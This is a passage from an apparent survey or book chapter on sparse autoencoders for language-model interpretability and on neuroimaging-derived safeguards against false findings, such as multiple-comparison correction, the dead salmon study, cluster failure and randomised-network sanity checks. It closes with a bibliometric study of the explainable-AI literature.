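The encoder *W*ₑ turns an activation vector *x* into feature strengths *f*, and the decoder *W*_d, whose columns are the dictionary, turns them back into an approximation of *x*. The vectors *b* and *c* are learned biases. The loss is the same as in sparse coding, but the code has to come from one pass through the encoder instead of a separate search for each input. Statisticians call this amortised inference, because the computation used to learn the encoder is spread over all later inputs.

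Lee Sharkey and colleagues at Conjecture, an AI safety company, first tried the method on artificial activations with twice as many features as dimensions. To their slight surprise, the decoder recovered the true directions across an almost tenfold range of penalties and with dictionaries up to eight times the true size. Results from a small language model looked different enough that the team called for more tests.

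In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) measured interpretability by having one language model describe each feature from sample texts and another predict the feature's activity from the description. The autoencoder's features scored higher than components from ICA and from principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variance. ICA was the best of the alternatives and matched the autoencoder in a later layer, despite having less training data. Cunningham and colleagues attribute ICA's performance to its search for non-Gaussian directions, since a rarely active feature is far from Gaussian, while interference from many other features looks like Gaussian noise.

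Bricken and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on 8 billion activation vectors from a layer of 512 neurons and focused on a dictionary of 4,096 features. One feature responded to Arabic script, and others responded to base64, a way of writing binary data as text.

These works acknowledge where the method came from. Conjecture's report cites Olshausen and Field's 1996 paper and work on sparse solutions by Chen, Donoho and others. Cunningham and colleagues cite Olshausen and Field's 1997 follow-up, a 2006 paper on efficient sparse coding algorithms, and a textbook by Wright and Ma for the theory that an absolute-value penalty can recover the true features. They also cite a 2021 application of dictionary learning to transformers by Yun and colleagues, including Olshausen and Yann LeCun, the first author of *Optimal Brain Damage*. Bricken and colleagues thank Olshausen for his comments. *Towards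 monosemanticity*, Anthropic's summary of their paper, describes the work as building on efforts in neuroscience, machine learning and statistics. This borrowing, which came from the study of vision and from signal processing rather than from brain scanning, is better documented than most in this history.

### Three features in a plane

A small case shows what the single pass through the encoder costs. Take three vectors *d*₁, *d*₂ and *d*₃ of length 1 in a plane, at 120 degrees to each other. Any two of them have a dot product of −½. Let the first two features be active at strength 1, so *x* = *d*₁ + *d*₂ and the true code is (1, 1, 0). With the three vectors as encoder weights and no biases, the encoder computes

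*d*₁ · *x* = 1 − ½ = ½
*d*₂ · *x* = −½ + 1 = ½
*d*₃ · *x* = −½ − ½ = −1

and the ReLU turns this into (½, ½, 0). The right features are active, but at half their strength, because each partly cancels the other.

Doubling the weights would correct the output for this input, but *d*₁ alone would then produce (2, 0, 0) instead of (1, 0, 0). No weights work for every pair of active features. A weight vector *w* that always read the first feature correctly would need *w* · *d*₁ = 1, *w* · *d*₂ = 0 and *w* · *d*₃ = 0. These dot products add up to 1, but they would have to add up to 0 because *d*₁ + *d*₂ + *d*₃ = 0. A bias would not help, since it would distort the reading when the features are weak. O'Neill and colleagues prove more generally that if two or more features can be active at once, an encoder with one linear layer and one nonlinearity can't recover every sparse code, even when compressed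 sensing guarantees that recovery is possible. They call the shortfall the amortisation gap.

An iterative solver closes the gap by correcting its first answer. The code (½, ½, 0) reconstructs only half of *x*. The solver sends the missing half through the same encoder weights, adds the result to the code and applies the ReLU, which gives (¾, ¾, 0). Each round halves the error, so the next gives (⅞, ⅞, 0).

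The sparsity penalty also shrinks the estimated feature strengths. In this example, the non-negative code that minimises the sparse coding loss is (1 − *λ*, 1 − *λ*, 0) for *λ* below 1, so a penalty of 0.1 reduces both strengths by a tenth. Several later autoencoders are designed to avoid this shrinkage. According to Barez and colleagues, gated autoencoders determine whether a feature is active separately from how strong it is, while TopK autoencoders drop the penalty and keep only the *k* largest encoder outputs. JumpReLU autoencoders learn a threshold for each feature.

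Even an exact solver finds (1, 1, 0) only if it is restricted to nonnegative codes. Since *d*₁ + *d*₂ = −*d*₃, the code (0, 0, −1) reproduces *x* with one active feature instead of two. The dictionary's spark is 3, which guarantees a unique code only when one feature is active. We can't tell from the activation vector alone which code is right, because that depends on whether the network ever uses the third feature with a negative sign.

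### Why researchers gave up the classical solvers

Sparse autoencoders keep two assumptions from signal processing, that features mix linearly and that few are active at once, but they don't use iterative inference. Bricken and colleagues chose autoencoders after trying several classical methods, partly because autoencoders can learn from billions of activation vectors. The researchers also worried that iterative methods might be "too strong" and recover features that the model itself can't access. An autoencoder's encoder resembles an ordinary layer of a language model, so it should find roughly what such a layer could find.

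Neuroscientists defend linear decoders with much the same argument. O'Neill and colleagues think the restriction is too strict for language models, whose representations arise from many rounds of computation. They tested the alternatives on eight-dimensional artificial data built from 16 features, three of them active at a time. When the methods had to learn both the dictionary and the codes, sparse coding's codes matched the true ones more than 10 per cent better than the autoencoder's did.

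They then trained three methods on activations from GPT-2 and measured how well a language model could predict each feature's activity from a written explanation, on a scale from 0 to 1. The standard autoencoder and an iterative solver both had median scores of about 0.6. An autoencoder with an extra hidden layer in its encoder scored 0.83, so a more powerful encoder doesn't have to make features harder to understand. The iterative solver did not improve on the standard autoencoder, but O'Neill and colleagues suspect that they had not trained it well. The scores don't measure whether GPT-2 uses the features.

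A learned encoder can compensate for some of the interference. Bricken and colleagues let the encoder and decoder weights differ, whereas Cunningham and colleagues mostly kept them the same. With separate weights, the encoder directions of similar features moved apart, which reduced confusion between them. In Neel Nanda's replication, the median cosine similarity between a feature's encoder and decoder directions was only 0.5. This difference fits Fel and colleagues' description of the encoder as a filter and the decoder as a pattern.

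Researchers have paid less attention to the recovery conditions. Barez and colleagues think that the atoms for a large language model probably overlap too much for the classical guarantees to hold. Some theorists have tried to show that the conditions could hold in trained networks. *From superposition to sparse codes* (2025) argues that the map from interpretable features to a network's activations must be linear, and then that compressed sensing makes sparse features recoverable from those activations. *Complete or Sparse* (2026) proves that, under certain assumptions about training, a classifier's learned representation has the same spark as the true mixing of its features. The sparse features are recoverable if that spark is greater than 2*k*. But such a proof must assume that the true mixing meets this condition, and nobody knows the true mixing for a language model.

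### Features that change with the random seed

Without known features to compare against, researchers can at least train an autoencoder twice and see whether both runs find the same dictionary. Conjecture's report proposed this check on the grounds that two wrong dictionaries would probably be wrong in different ways. Bricken and colleagues compared features from two language models that differed only in their random seeds. A typical feature's activity had a correlation of 0.72 with that of its closest match in the other model, compared with 0.46 for a typical neuron. However, Barez and colleagues report that few comparisons of newer autoencoders have accounted for variation between seeds.

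That variation can be large. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders with 131,000 features on one layer of Llama 3 8B, changing only the seed, and found that just 30 per cent of the features were shared across seeds. TopK autoencoders depended more on the seed than those with the original penalty, even at the same level of sparsity. Paulo and Belrose concluded that the features are a useful way to divide up activation space, not a complete list of what the model uses. Cunningham and colleagues had seen a hint of this in 2023, when they increased the penalty and found that sparsity and reconstruction error changed smoothly, with no setting that stood out as the right one.

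Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, offer a partial defence. For each feature, they estimated the probability that a similar one reappears in an autoencoder trained with another seed. The stable features accounted for most of the reconstruction and most of the effect on the model's predictions. The unstable ones had little effect individually and mostly responded to rare details of spelling or wording, but together they covered the same low-dimensional subspaces from run to run. If a model represents something as a plane rather than a line, two autoencoders can recover the same plane with different axes, so a researcher could trust the plane but not the meaning of either axis.

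A stable dictionary doesn't guarantee stable codes. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) proves that with some dictionaries, two encoders can reconstruct the data equally well but activate different features. In the plane example, the codes (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, −1) show how this can happen.

Nelson and colleagues changed a TopK autoencoder in three ways. They allowed negative feature strengths, replaced the single encoding step with five, and added a penalty that pushes atoms towards right angles if they might be active together. The penalty is a relaxed form of the restricted isometry property that covers only combinations of atoms likely to occur in the data. The table shows how well autoencoders with different seeds agreed. The dictionary columns give the average cosine similarity of matched atoms, and the code columns give the number of features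 active in both autoencoders divided by the number active in either.

| Autoencoder | Dictionary, artificial data | Codes, artificial data | Dictionary, Pythia-160M | Codes, Pythia-160M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard TopK | 0.606 | 0.113 | 0.813 | 0.398 |
| With negative strengths | 0.935 | 0.487 | 0.873 | 0.631 |
| With the penalty as well | 0.933 | 0.487 | 0.858 | 0.526 |
| With five encoding steps as well | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.797 | 0.375 |

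On artificial data with randomly chosen atoms, all three changes together made the results almost perfectly reproducible. On activations from the language model Pythia-160M, the five-step encoder reconstructed the data best but was the least reproducible. Nelson and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of training it. This is consistent with *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026), which notes that the amortisation gap disappears only if the encoder is both expressive enough and trained well enough. Another possible explanation is that real activations are not sparse sums of fixed atoms. Nelson and colleagues describe autoencoders as covering curved surfaces with flat patches, which can be done in many ways.

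### Absorption and comparisons with probes

A perfectly reproducible feature can still fail to detect the concept it seems to represent. Barez and colleagues describe one such failure, which Chanin and colleagues named absorption. A feature for "starts with S" may not activate on the word "short" because a feature for that word already includes part of the "starts with S" direction.

The sparsity penalty encourages this. Suppose the activation for "short" is *s* + *t*, where *s* and *t* are perpendicular unit vectors for the first letter and the word. Two separate features, each at strength 1, have a total strength of 2. A single feature along (*s* + *t*)/√2 reproduces the same vector with a strength of √2, or about 1.41. This lowers the loss, but leaves the "starts with S" feature inactive on "short".

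Larger dictionaries can make features more specialised in other ways. In Bricken and colleagues' smallest dictionary, one feature responded to all base64 text. The next dictionary, eight times larger, had three base64 features, including one mainly for letters and one mainly for digits. The third puzzled them until they noticed it responded to base64 strings that encode ordinary text. Nobody had thought to look for this feature, which is a good argument for a method that doesn't need labels. But the number of features depends on the size of the dictionary, and Bricken and colleagues accept that there may be no correct number.

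Chanin and colleagues test for absorption by comparing autoencoder features with a linear probe. They look for inputs on which the probe for a concept responds strongly but the matching feature does not, while another active feature points partly in the probe's direction. If a researcher already has the labels to train the probe, the autoencoder may be unnecessary. Barez and colleagues call probes and other supervised methods "more direct instruments" when the concept is known in advance. Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave sparse autoencoders lower priority in 2025 after comparing them with probes.

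*Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) gives the main reply, that autoencoders are for finding concepts nobody has specified. On this view, it doesn't count against them that a probe does better on a known concept, because the probe was trained with labels. The base64 feature is the kind of discovery that supports this defence. The defence is harder to apply to monitoring, where missed cases matter even if researchers didn't expect to find the feature.

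Making sparse autoencoders more reproducible has not yet made them clearly more useful for known concepts. Nelson and colleagues tested how well a few features from each of their four versions could predict labelled concepts. The accuracies were all between 0.906 and 0.909, even though the versions differed widely in stability. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* finds that linear probes and sparse autoencoders both fail at compositional generalisation, the ability to handle familiar concepts in new combinations. It recommends going back to sparse coding.

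### Matching pursuit and other solvers return

Since 2024, researchers have reintroduced much of what the first autoencoders left out. The simplest approach keeps the trained decoder, and with it the learned dictionary, but replaces the encoder with a search for the best code for each input. The search takes more computation per input, but O'Neill and colleagues found that it gave the most accurate codes when the true dictionary was known.

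Other designs build a fixed number of solver steps into the encoder, which is called unrolling. Nelson and colleagues took their five-step encoder from a 2010 paper by Karol Gregor and LeCun, who had found that a simple one-step network predicted sparse codes poorly even when the dictionary was fixed. This was more than a decade before sparse autoencoders became popular in interpretability.

*From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) does the same with matching pursuit, which Mallat and Zhang published in 1993. Matching pursuit picks the atom that best matches the data point, subtracts its contribution, and repeats the process on the remainder. The resulting autoencoder, MP-SAE, can find features that become visible only after it has removed others, such as a specific concept within a general one. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that MP-SAE works well when features are highly correlated,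 which is a case where one-step encoders do poorly.

In the plane example, matching pursuit restricted to positive strengths first picks *d*₁ or *d*₂, which match *x* equally well, and then picks the other. Orthogonal matching pursuit, which refits all the chosen strengths after each pick, reaches (1, 1, 0) in those two steps. If negative strengths are allowed, it picks *d*₃ first and stops at (0, 0, −1). So a better solver can remove the encoder's error without showing which description is true of the network.

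Bricken and colleagues' worry about overly strong methods applies to these solvers too. Barez and colleagues recommend testing features by intervention, for example by checking whether removing a feature removes the behaviour it is supposed to explain. They also describe work by Miller and colleagues, who made the network fit the theory by fine-tuning a language model together with its autoencoder while keeping the atoms nearly at right angles to each other. This makes the codes easier to recover, but the codes then describe the fine-tuned model, which may not compute its answers the same way as the original.

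## Tests against false findings

A sparse autoencoder returns a dictionary even if the network has no sparse features, just as brain-mapping software returns a map even if the brain responded to nothing. Neuroimaging researchers developed several ways to catch such false findings, often after embarrassing failures. Interpretability researchers have since had similar failures.

### Thousands of tests at once

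If Mørch and colleagues' PET scans had contained only noise, testing each of the 34,863 voxels at a threshold of *p* = 0.05 would still have marked about 1,743 of them as active. Early fMRI researchers commonly used a threshold of 0.001, but *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging* points out that even this threshold produces about 100 false positives in 100,000 voxels.

Family-wise correction limits the chance of even one false positive anywhere in the map. The simplest version, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests:

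0.05 / 34,863 ≈ 0.0000014

If every voxel is noise, the chance that any of them passes is then at most 5 per cent. *Deficient approaches to human neuroimaging* explains that this is too strict for brain scans, because the voxels are correlated and so there are fewer independent tests than voxels. Random field theory gives a less strict correction that accounts for the map's estimated smoothness.

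False-discovery correction accepts some false positives but limits their expected share of the voxels that pass. The usual procedure sorts the *p*-values from smallest to largest and accepts the first *k* voxels, using the largest *k* for which

*k*-th smallest *p*-value ≤ 0.05 × *k* / 34,863

Suppose 1,000 voxels really respond and all have *p*-values below 0.001. The cut-off is then about 0.0015, and roughly 1,051 voxels pass, of which 51 are false. The Bonferroni correction would miss every responding voxel with a *p*-value above 0.0000014.

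*An Updated Survey on Statistical Thresholding and Sample Size of fMRI Studies* cites an earlier survey in which 41 per cent of 241 fMRI studies from 2007 to 2012 reported no formal correction for multiple comparisons.

### The dead salmon

In 2009 Craig Bennett and colleagues put a dead Atlantic salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. At an uncorrected threshold of 0.001, 16 of 8,064 voxels passed, including a cluster in the salmon's brain cavity. Both kinds of correction for multiple comparisons removed all 16.

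The standard corrections gave the right answer, so the salmon study doesn't prove that fMRI doesn't work, as people often claim. Bennett and colleagues also ran the analysis without corrections to expose the common but far from universal practice of skipping them. They compared the photographs only with rest, so the result had nothing to do with particular emotions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, which takes its name from the study, overstates the result when it describes the regions as "predictive of social emotions".

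### Selecting and measuring on the same data

Correction does not prevent circular analysis, in which a researcher selects voxels for a strong effect and then measures the effect in the same data. Edward Vul and colleagues drew attention to the problem in 2009, puzzled by studies that reported correlations above 0.8 between brain activity and personality scores. Both measurements are too imprecise for that. If repeated personality tests correlate at 0.8 and repeated scans at 0.7, the expected correlation between personality scores and brain activity can't exceed √(0.8 × 0.7), or about 0.75.

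Vul and colleagues surveyed the researchers behind 55 articles. More than half said they had computed a correlation for every voxel, kept the voxels above a threshold and reported the average correlation among them. With 16 participants, a correlation must be at least 0.74 to reach *p* = 0.001, so the average reported at that threshold will be at least 0.74 even if the data are pure noise. A stricter threshold makes the exaggeration worse, because only higher correlations pass.

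The remedy is to choose the voxels using one part of the data and measure the correlation on another. Similarly, a researcher who searches 131,072 autoencoder features for the one that best matches a concept needs to test the match on texts that were not used in the search.

### Inflated clusters

Many fMRI studies test clusters of neighbouring voxels instead of single ones. The software keeps every voxel with a p-value below an initial threshold, such as 0.01, and calculates how large a cluster could arise from noise alone. Only larger clusters count as findings.

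In *Cluster failure* (2016), Anders Eklund, Thomas Nichols and Hans Knutsson checked this calculation on scans of healthy people at rest. They analysed the scans as if the people had been doing a task, or compared one random group with another, so any effect they found would be false. They ran 3 million group analyses with the three main software packages and a permutation test. A valid method should give a false finding in 5 per cent of analyses. The packages' single-voxel tests stayed below that rate, but their cluster tests exceeded it. Some settings gave false positives up to 70 per cent of the time, according to Miller's *Brain scans are prone to false positives, study says* (2016).

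*Cluster failure revisited* (Eklund, Knutsson and Nichols, 2018) traces the problem to two false assumptions in the software. The first is that the correlation between voxels falls off with distance like a bell curve. In real scans it has a longer tail, so noise forms larger clusters than the software predicts. The second is that scans are equally smooth everywhere in the brain. The errors were much worse with an initial threshold of 0.01 than with 0.001.

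A permutation test needs neither assumption. To compare two groups, the researcher shuffles the group labels many times and records the largest cluster each time. A cluster in the unshuffled data counts only if it is larger than 95 per cent of these recorded clusters. The shuffled data keep the correlations of the real scans, whatever their shape. The test had the right error rate for two groups but sometimes failed for a single group, where the researcher flips the signs of people's maps instead of shuffling labels. Eklund and colleagues fixed this failure by removing artefacts with independent component analysis and testing for effects in both directions.

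Some critics objected that every participant had the same made-up task schedule, so the "false" findings might reflect something the participants really did at the same moments. Eklund and colleagues then gave each participant a different schedule, and the error rates did not fall.

The 2016 paper stated that its results "question the validity of some 40,000 fMRI studies". Nichols later corrected this, as Discover's *Cluster Failure* recounts, clarifying that the figure was the total number of fMRI studies, not the number of invalid ones. The 2018 estimate is that at least 10 per cent of 23,000 studies used the most problematic threshold, and even among those, a strong effect may well be real.

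### Seventy teams and one dataset

Researchers who use valid tests can still reach different conclusions. For *Variability in the analysis of a single neuroimaging dataset by many teams* (2020), Botvinik-Nezer, Holzmeister and colleagues gave 70 teams the same fMRI data from 108 people making decisions about gambles. Each team answered nine yes-or-no questions about activity in particular brain regions.

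No two teams analysed the data in the same way. The share of teams answering yes was 84 per cent for one question, about 6 per cent for three others, and between 21 and 37 per cent for the remaining five. On average, a fifth of the teams disagreed with the majority.

The teams' unthresholded maps were often much more alike than their answers. If a region scores just above the threshold in one analysis and just below it in another, the teams give opposite answers on almost identical evidence. Taylor, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Go Figure*, report that a reanalysis showing the weaker values found more agreement than people had recognised. They recommend fading these values instead of hiding them, since a voxel below the threshold may still respond. Germani, Fromont and colleagues (2025), in *HCP Multi-Pipeline*, say it is still unclear why different analyses diverge, and they published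 results from 24 analysis pipelines on 1,080 people to help answer the question.

### Scaling a map by its variability

NPAIRS, a framework that Stephen Strother, Hansen and colleagues published in 2002, measures how much a map changes when the participants change. The researcher splits the participants into two halves at random, trains a model on each half and makes a map from each. Let *a*ᵢ and *b*ᵢ be the two values for voxel *i*. Over many random splits, a scaled map in this spirit is

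*z*ᵢ = average of (*a*ᵢ + *b*ᵢ)/2, divided by the square root of the average of (*a*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ)²/4

The numerator is the voxel's typical value. The denominator estimates that value's standard deviation from the difference between the halves, where any true effect cancels because it is the same in both. The halves must contain different people, not just different scans.

Suppose one voxel scores 10 and 2 in the two halves and another scores 3.2 and 2.8. The first has the higher average, 6 against 3. But if these scores are typical of all splits, the scaled values are 1.5 and 15, so the second voxel is far more reliable.

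Hansen and Rieger recommend this resampling to interpretability researchers, along with a way to put maps from different methods on a common scale and average them. Resampling reduces the risk of interpreting a pattern that appeared in the sample by chance, but it does not detect an error that recurs in every sample, such as the stable distractor weights in Haufe and colleagues' simulations.

### Randomised weights and labels

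Researchers who study image classifiers usually have plenty of data, so they worried less about sampling noise than about whether a saliency map depends on the network at all. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed two tests. The first replaces a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and compares the maps before and after. The second compares maps from a network trained on the true labels with maps from one trained on shuffled labels, which can memorise its training images but learns nothing general about how images relate to their labels.

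Plain gradients and GradCAM, which uses gradients at the last convolutional layer, passed both tests. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative values as it passes gradients back through the network, failed. Its maps stayed almost the same even when every layer of a large image classifier had random weights. They resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that marks sharp changes in brightness and involves no learning.

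Adebayo and colleagues showed how edges can appear in the saliency map of an untrained network. In a network with one layer of random filters, the gradient at a pixel depends on the pattern of active units nearby. This pattern is the same throughout a uniform area and changes at an edge, so the gradient changes there too.

Gradient-times-input and integrated gradients gave mixed results. Their maps still looked like the object after randomisation, but the signs were scrambled, and the rank correlation with the original map fell to about zero when signs were included. The resemblance comes from multiplying by the input, which keeps a black background at zero whatever the gradient is.

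Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argued that the choice of task influenced these results. A standard digit image contains only the digit. A trained network should use it, and a random network will probably respond to it too, so similar saliency maps for the two networks don't prove that the method doesn't depend on the network.

Researchers designed tasks in which the maps for a trained network and a random one should differ. In one task, each picture combined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one of them determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted both photographs for the random network but only the relevant one for the trained network, so it can reflect what a network has learned. On ordinary photographs, however, a researcher still can't tell from the map whether the network was trained.

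Binder and colleagues, who argue that noise passes the randomisation test, also report that two tests can disagree about the same method. Guided backpropagation fails the randomisation test, which randomises the network's weights, but it predicts the effect of blurring image patches better than gradients or integrated gradients do. Even so, the randomisation test has become a routine minimum requirement. *One Wave To Explain Them All* (2024) applies it to a new method on 1,000 photographs, and *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies it to a new architecture.

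### Shifting the input

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, changed the network in a way that should make no difference. They added a constant vector *m* to every input and adjusted each first-layer bias to cancel it:

*w* · (*x* + *m*) + (*b* − *w* · *m*) = *w* · *x* + *b*

The two networks have the same weights, activations, gradients and outputs. Kindermans and colleagues argued that their saliency maps should be the same too.

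Gradient times input fails this test. Suppose a network outputs its input *x*, and *x* is 1. The method assigns 1 to the input. If the input is shifted by −1 and the network adds 1 to compensate, the output is still 1, but the method now assigns 0 to the input. Basic relevance propagation fails for the same reason. By choosing the shift carefully, Kindermans and colleagues could make a hand-drawn cat appear in the explanation of a digit.

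Whether integrated gradients passes the test depends on the baseline. When the pixel range changed from [0, 1] to [−1, 0], it failed with a baseline of zero but passed with a baseline set to the darkest pixel value. With a checkerboard-shaped shift, it failed with both. Shifting the baseline by the same vector as the data would restore the original map exactly, because the difference between input and baseline would not change. The failures therefore reflect the choice of baseline rather than a fault in the integration.

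PatternAttribution passed because it uses covariances, which don't change when a constant is added to the data. Its use of covariances comes from the neuroimaging formula for turning filters into patterns.

### Sparse autoencoders on random networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied Adebayo and colleagues' idea to sparse autoencoders in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained autoencoders on language models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. They scored each feature much as Cunningham and colleagues had, by how well a language model's description of it predicted where it was active.

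In many settings, random and trained models had similar scores. The gap was clearest in the smallest models and narrower at 6.9 billion parameters. As a control, Heap and colleagues replaced each word's usual vector with fresh random noise in a trained model, and the scores fell to near chance. This showed that the random models could score well because they still received consistent information about the words.

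In every layer of the random models, a typical feature responded to only one word or a few, while features in the trained models responded to a wider range of words in later layers. A feature that detects a single word is easy to describe, so it earns a high score even in a network that has learned nothing. The scores measure how easily a feature can be described, which researchers had often treated as evidence of learned computation.

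In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) left the language model intact and randomised parts of the autoencoder. They froze either the encoder or the decoder at random values, or let the decoder's directions move only slightly from their random starting values. These autoencoders scored close to fully trained ones on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), on predicting labelled concepts from a few features (0.69 against 0.72) and on targeted edits to the model's behaviour (0.73 against 0.72).

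The last version is less random than it sounds. Each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting value, but that allows a cosine similarity of up to 0.6 with a direction at right angles to the start, so it could still learn a good deal.

Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial data from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions. When some features were much rarer than others, three of four autoencoder designs recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of all the features, while explaining about 71 per cent of the variance. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43 per cent. The autoencoders found mostly the common features, which contribute most to the reconstruction.

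### Testing against random networks

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* begins with a demonstration modelled on the dead salmon fMRI study. The researchers gave BERT, an early transformer language model, random weights and ran 300 film reviews through it. They tested whether the main directions of variation in each layer correlated with positive or negative sentiment. Some did when the tests were not corrected for multiple comparisons. A probe also predicted sentiment better than chance.

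The paper acknowledges that correction would probably remove the correlations. The probe is a harder case, because a random network still gives each word its own vector. The average of these vectors over a review therefore depends on which words the review contains, and a probe can learn that "awful" goes with bad reviews. The probe detects real information about the review, but the network has not learned that information.

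The proposed remedy is to compare the trained network with many random ones. The researcher runs the same analysis on *B* random versions of the network and computes

*p* = (1 + number of random versions that score at least as high) / (*B* + 1)

With 100 random versions, the results depended on the task:

| Probe target | Compared with chance | Compared with random networks |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, BERT | Every layer better | No layer significantly better |
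| Parts of speech, BERT | Better | Only the middle layers significantly better |
| Location of named places, Pythia-160M | Better | Clearly better in the final layers |

For the places, the random versions kept the trained word vectors. These vectors alone explained about 45 per cent of the variation in latitude and longitude. Adding random layers reduced that to about 38 per cent, while the trained layers did slightly better than the word vectors alone. If the trained layers had been compared only with chance, knowledge already in the word vectors would have been attributed to the layers.

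BERT may still compute something about sentiment despite this result. The trained network's advantage grew in later layers, and a more sensitive test might have detected it. A researcher who applies the test to several layers also needs to correct for multiple comparisons. With 100 random versions, the smallest possible *p*-value is 0.0099, but a Bonferroni correction for 12 layers requires 0.0042, which takes at least 239 versions.

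### Several explanations that fit equally well

According to the same paper, random networks reveal only part of the problem. The more basic problem is non-identifiability, which means that several incompatible explanations fit the evidence equally well, so more data of the same kind wouldn't show which is correct.

The two redundant units from the lesion example show how different circuits can pass the same test. Both *a* and *b* copy an input that is 0 or 1, and the output is the larger of the two. A circuit is a proposed set of responsible parts. A common way to test one is to set everything outside it to zero and check whether the output stays the same. A circuit of only *a*, only *b*, or both units passes this test. Preferring the smallest circuit still leaves a choice between *a* and *b*, which are interchangeable.

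Activation patching can distinguish these circuits. Copying *a* = 1 into a run where the input is 0 raises the real output to 1, but the circuit with only *b* predicts 0. The same test on *b* rules out the circuit with only *a*, leaving only the circuit with both units. In a large network, nobody knows in advance which interventions will distinguish the candidates, and the paper recommends reporting all the explanations that remain.

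The sparse coding example has a similar identifiability problem, since two codes describe the same activation vector. The remedy there, though, is to restrict which codes are allowed, for instance by ruling out negative strengths. This restriction is an assumption, and if it is wrong, it will lead to the wrong explanation with no sign of the error.

Unlike Bennett and colleagues' salmon result, which was a false positive that a known correction removed, the circuits containing *a* or *b* alone describe something true about the network, since either unit is enough to produce the output. The error is to present one of them as the whole mechanism. Some researchers reply that better methods will solve such problems, or that an explanation need only be useful. The paper argues that many of the better methods are themselves statistical remedies, and that testing for usefulness without a null model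 can also produce false findings.

### Which safeguards crossed over

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) cites the dead salmon study, Vul and colleagues, Eklund and colleagues, and the 70-team study. These citations show that neuroimaging's warnings reached interpretability, but interpretability researchers had already been testing against random networks for years.

Those tests came from statistics and machine learning rather than neuroimaging. Adebayo and colleagues describe their method as derived from the statistical randomisation test, and credit the shuffled labels to work by Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues on networks that memorise random labels. Their references include no work on neuroimaging statistics. Heap and colleagues cite Adebayo and colleagues. Adebayo had written the input-shift paper with Sven Dähne, a co-author of Haufe's, but nothing suggests that the randomisation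 tests came from Dähne. The permutation tests in fMRI, the shuffled labels in machine learning and the control tasks for probes look like three applications of the same idea from statistics.

Neural networks also allow a stronger version of the test, because researchers can randomise the system they are studying. Neuroscientists can't randomise a person's synapses and repeat the scan, so Eklund and colleagues used resting volunteers and Bennett and colleagues used a dead salmon. In a network, researchers can randomise one layer, all layers or only the labels, and each choice tests a different claim. Some of these comparisons require no more computation than running the model once.

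Measures of uncertainty have spread less. Hansen and Rieger name only one use of the NPAIRS tools outside neuroimaging, in the diagnosis of skin cancer, and complain that interpretability researchers overlook these tools. Formal tests exist for some claims, including the tests for circuits that Claudia Shi and colleagues proposed in 2024. Researchers have also begun to repeat autoencoder training with different seeds and to measure how much small choices in the analysis change a circuit. In these studies, though, one group usually varies its own method. The 70-team study gave independent groups the same data and let them choose how to analyze it, which also exposes assumptions that a single group would not think to vary.

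## What citations and venues show

Individual papers document a few clear borrowings, such as the formula that turns filters into patterns and the use of sparse coding. Determining whether such borrowing is typical requires looking at the whole literature. Several groups have mapped thousands of papers on explainable AI and the citations between them, but none set out to measure borrowing from neuroimaging, and the ways they collected papers limit what their maps can show about it.

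### How XAI-Scholar selects papers

*Trends in Explainable AI (XAI) Literature* (Jacovi, 2023) describes XAI-Scholar, a collection of 5,199 papers on explainable AI as of the end of 2022. Jacovi first searched for papers whose titles and abstracts contained at least two of 20 keywords, among them "interpretability", "feature attribution", "saliency" and "model explanation", and found 3,101. Existing reading lists added 766. Jacovi then hand-picked 648 more from the 2,000 works that these papers cited most. A last search applied the two-keyword rule to the references and citations of everything in the collection and added 709 papers. Jacovi deleted 25 errors to reach the final total.

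The two-keyword rule admits few irrelevant papers (99 of 100 randomly sampled search results were on topic), but it favours authors who use recent vocabulary. The title of the 1995 PET paper, *Visualization of neural networks using saliency maps*, contains only one of the keywords, so the paper would qualify only if its abstract contained another. The titles of Haufe and colleagues' paper on weight vectors and Rasmussen and colleagues' two papers on sensitivity maps contain none. Such papers could still enter through a reading list or hand selection, but only if someone already regarded them as explainable AI. Jacovi acknowledges a bias towards computer science, influential papers and authors who use the keywords.

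The labels that assign each paper to a field are also unreliable. Jacovi lists the ten works labeled psychology that the collection's computer science papers cite most. One is *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt and colleagues' mathematical analysis of relevance propagation, and another compares gradient methods for deep networks. Neither is about psychology. Anyone who used these labels to measure how much computer scientists draw on psychology and neuroscience would wrongly count citations to machine learning papers.

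### Citations between research areas

*Knowledge Transfer, Knowledge Gaps, and Knowledge Silos in Citation Networks* (Cunningham and Greene, 2024) starts from Jacovi's collection and adds every paper with a citation link to more than one paper in it. The resulting network has 20,604 papers, published between 1889 and 2023, and 306,668 citations. For each year, an algorithm grouped papers with many citations among themselves into research areas. It found 435 areas over the whole period, 163 of which had dissolved by 2023.

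To find the field's foundations, Cunningham and Greene looked for long-lived areas that connected many others between 2000 and 2010. They found them in computer science, statistics and psychology. They then checked how often recent areas cited these foundations and how often they cited topics that had become central since 2020. Areas in computer vision relied more on the recent topics.

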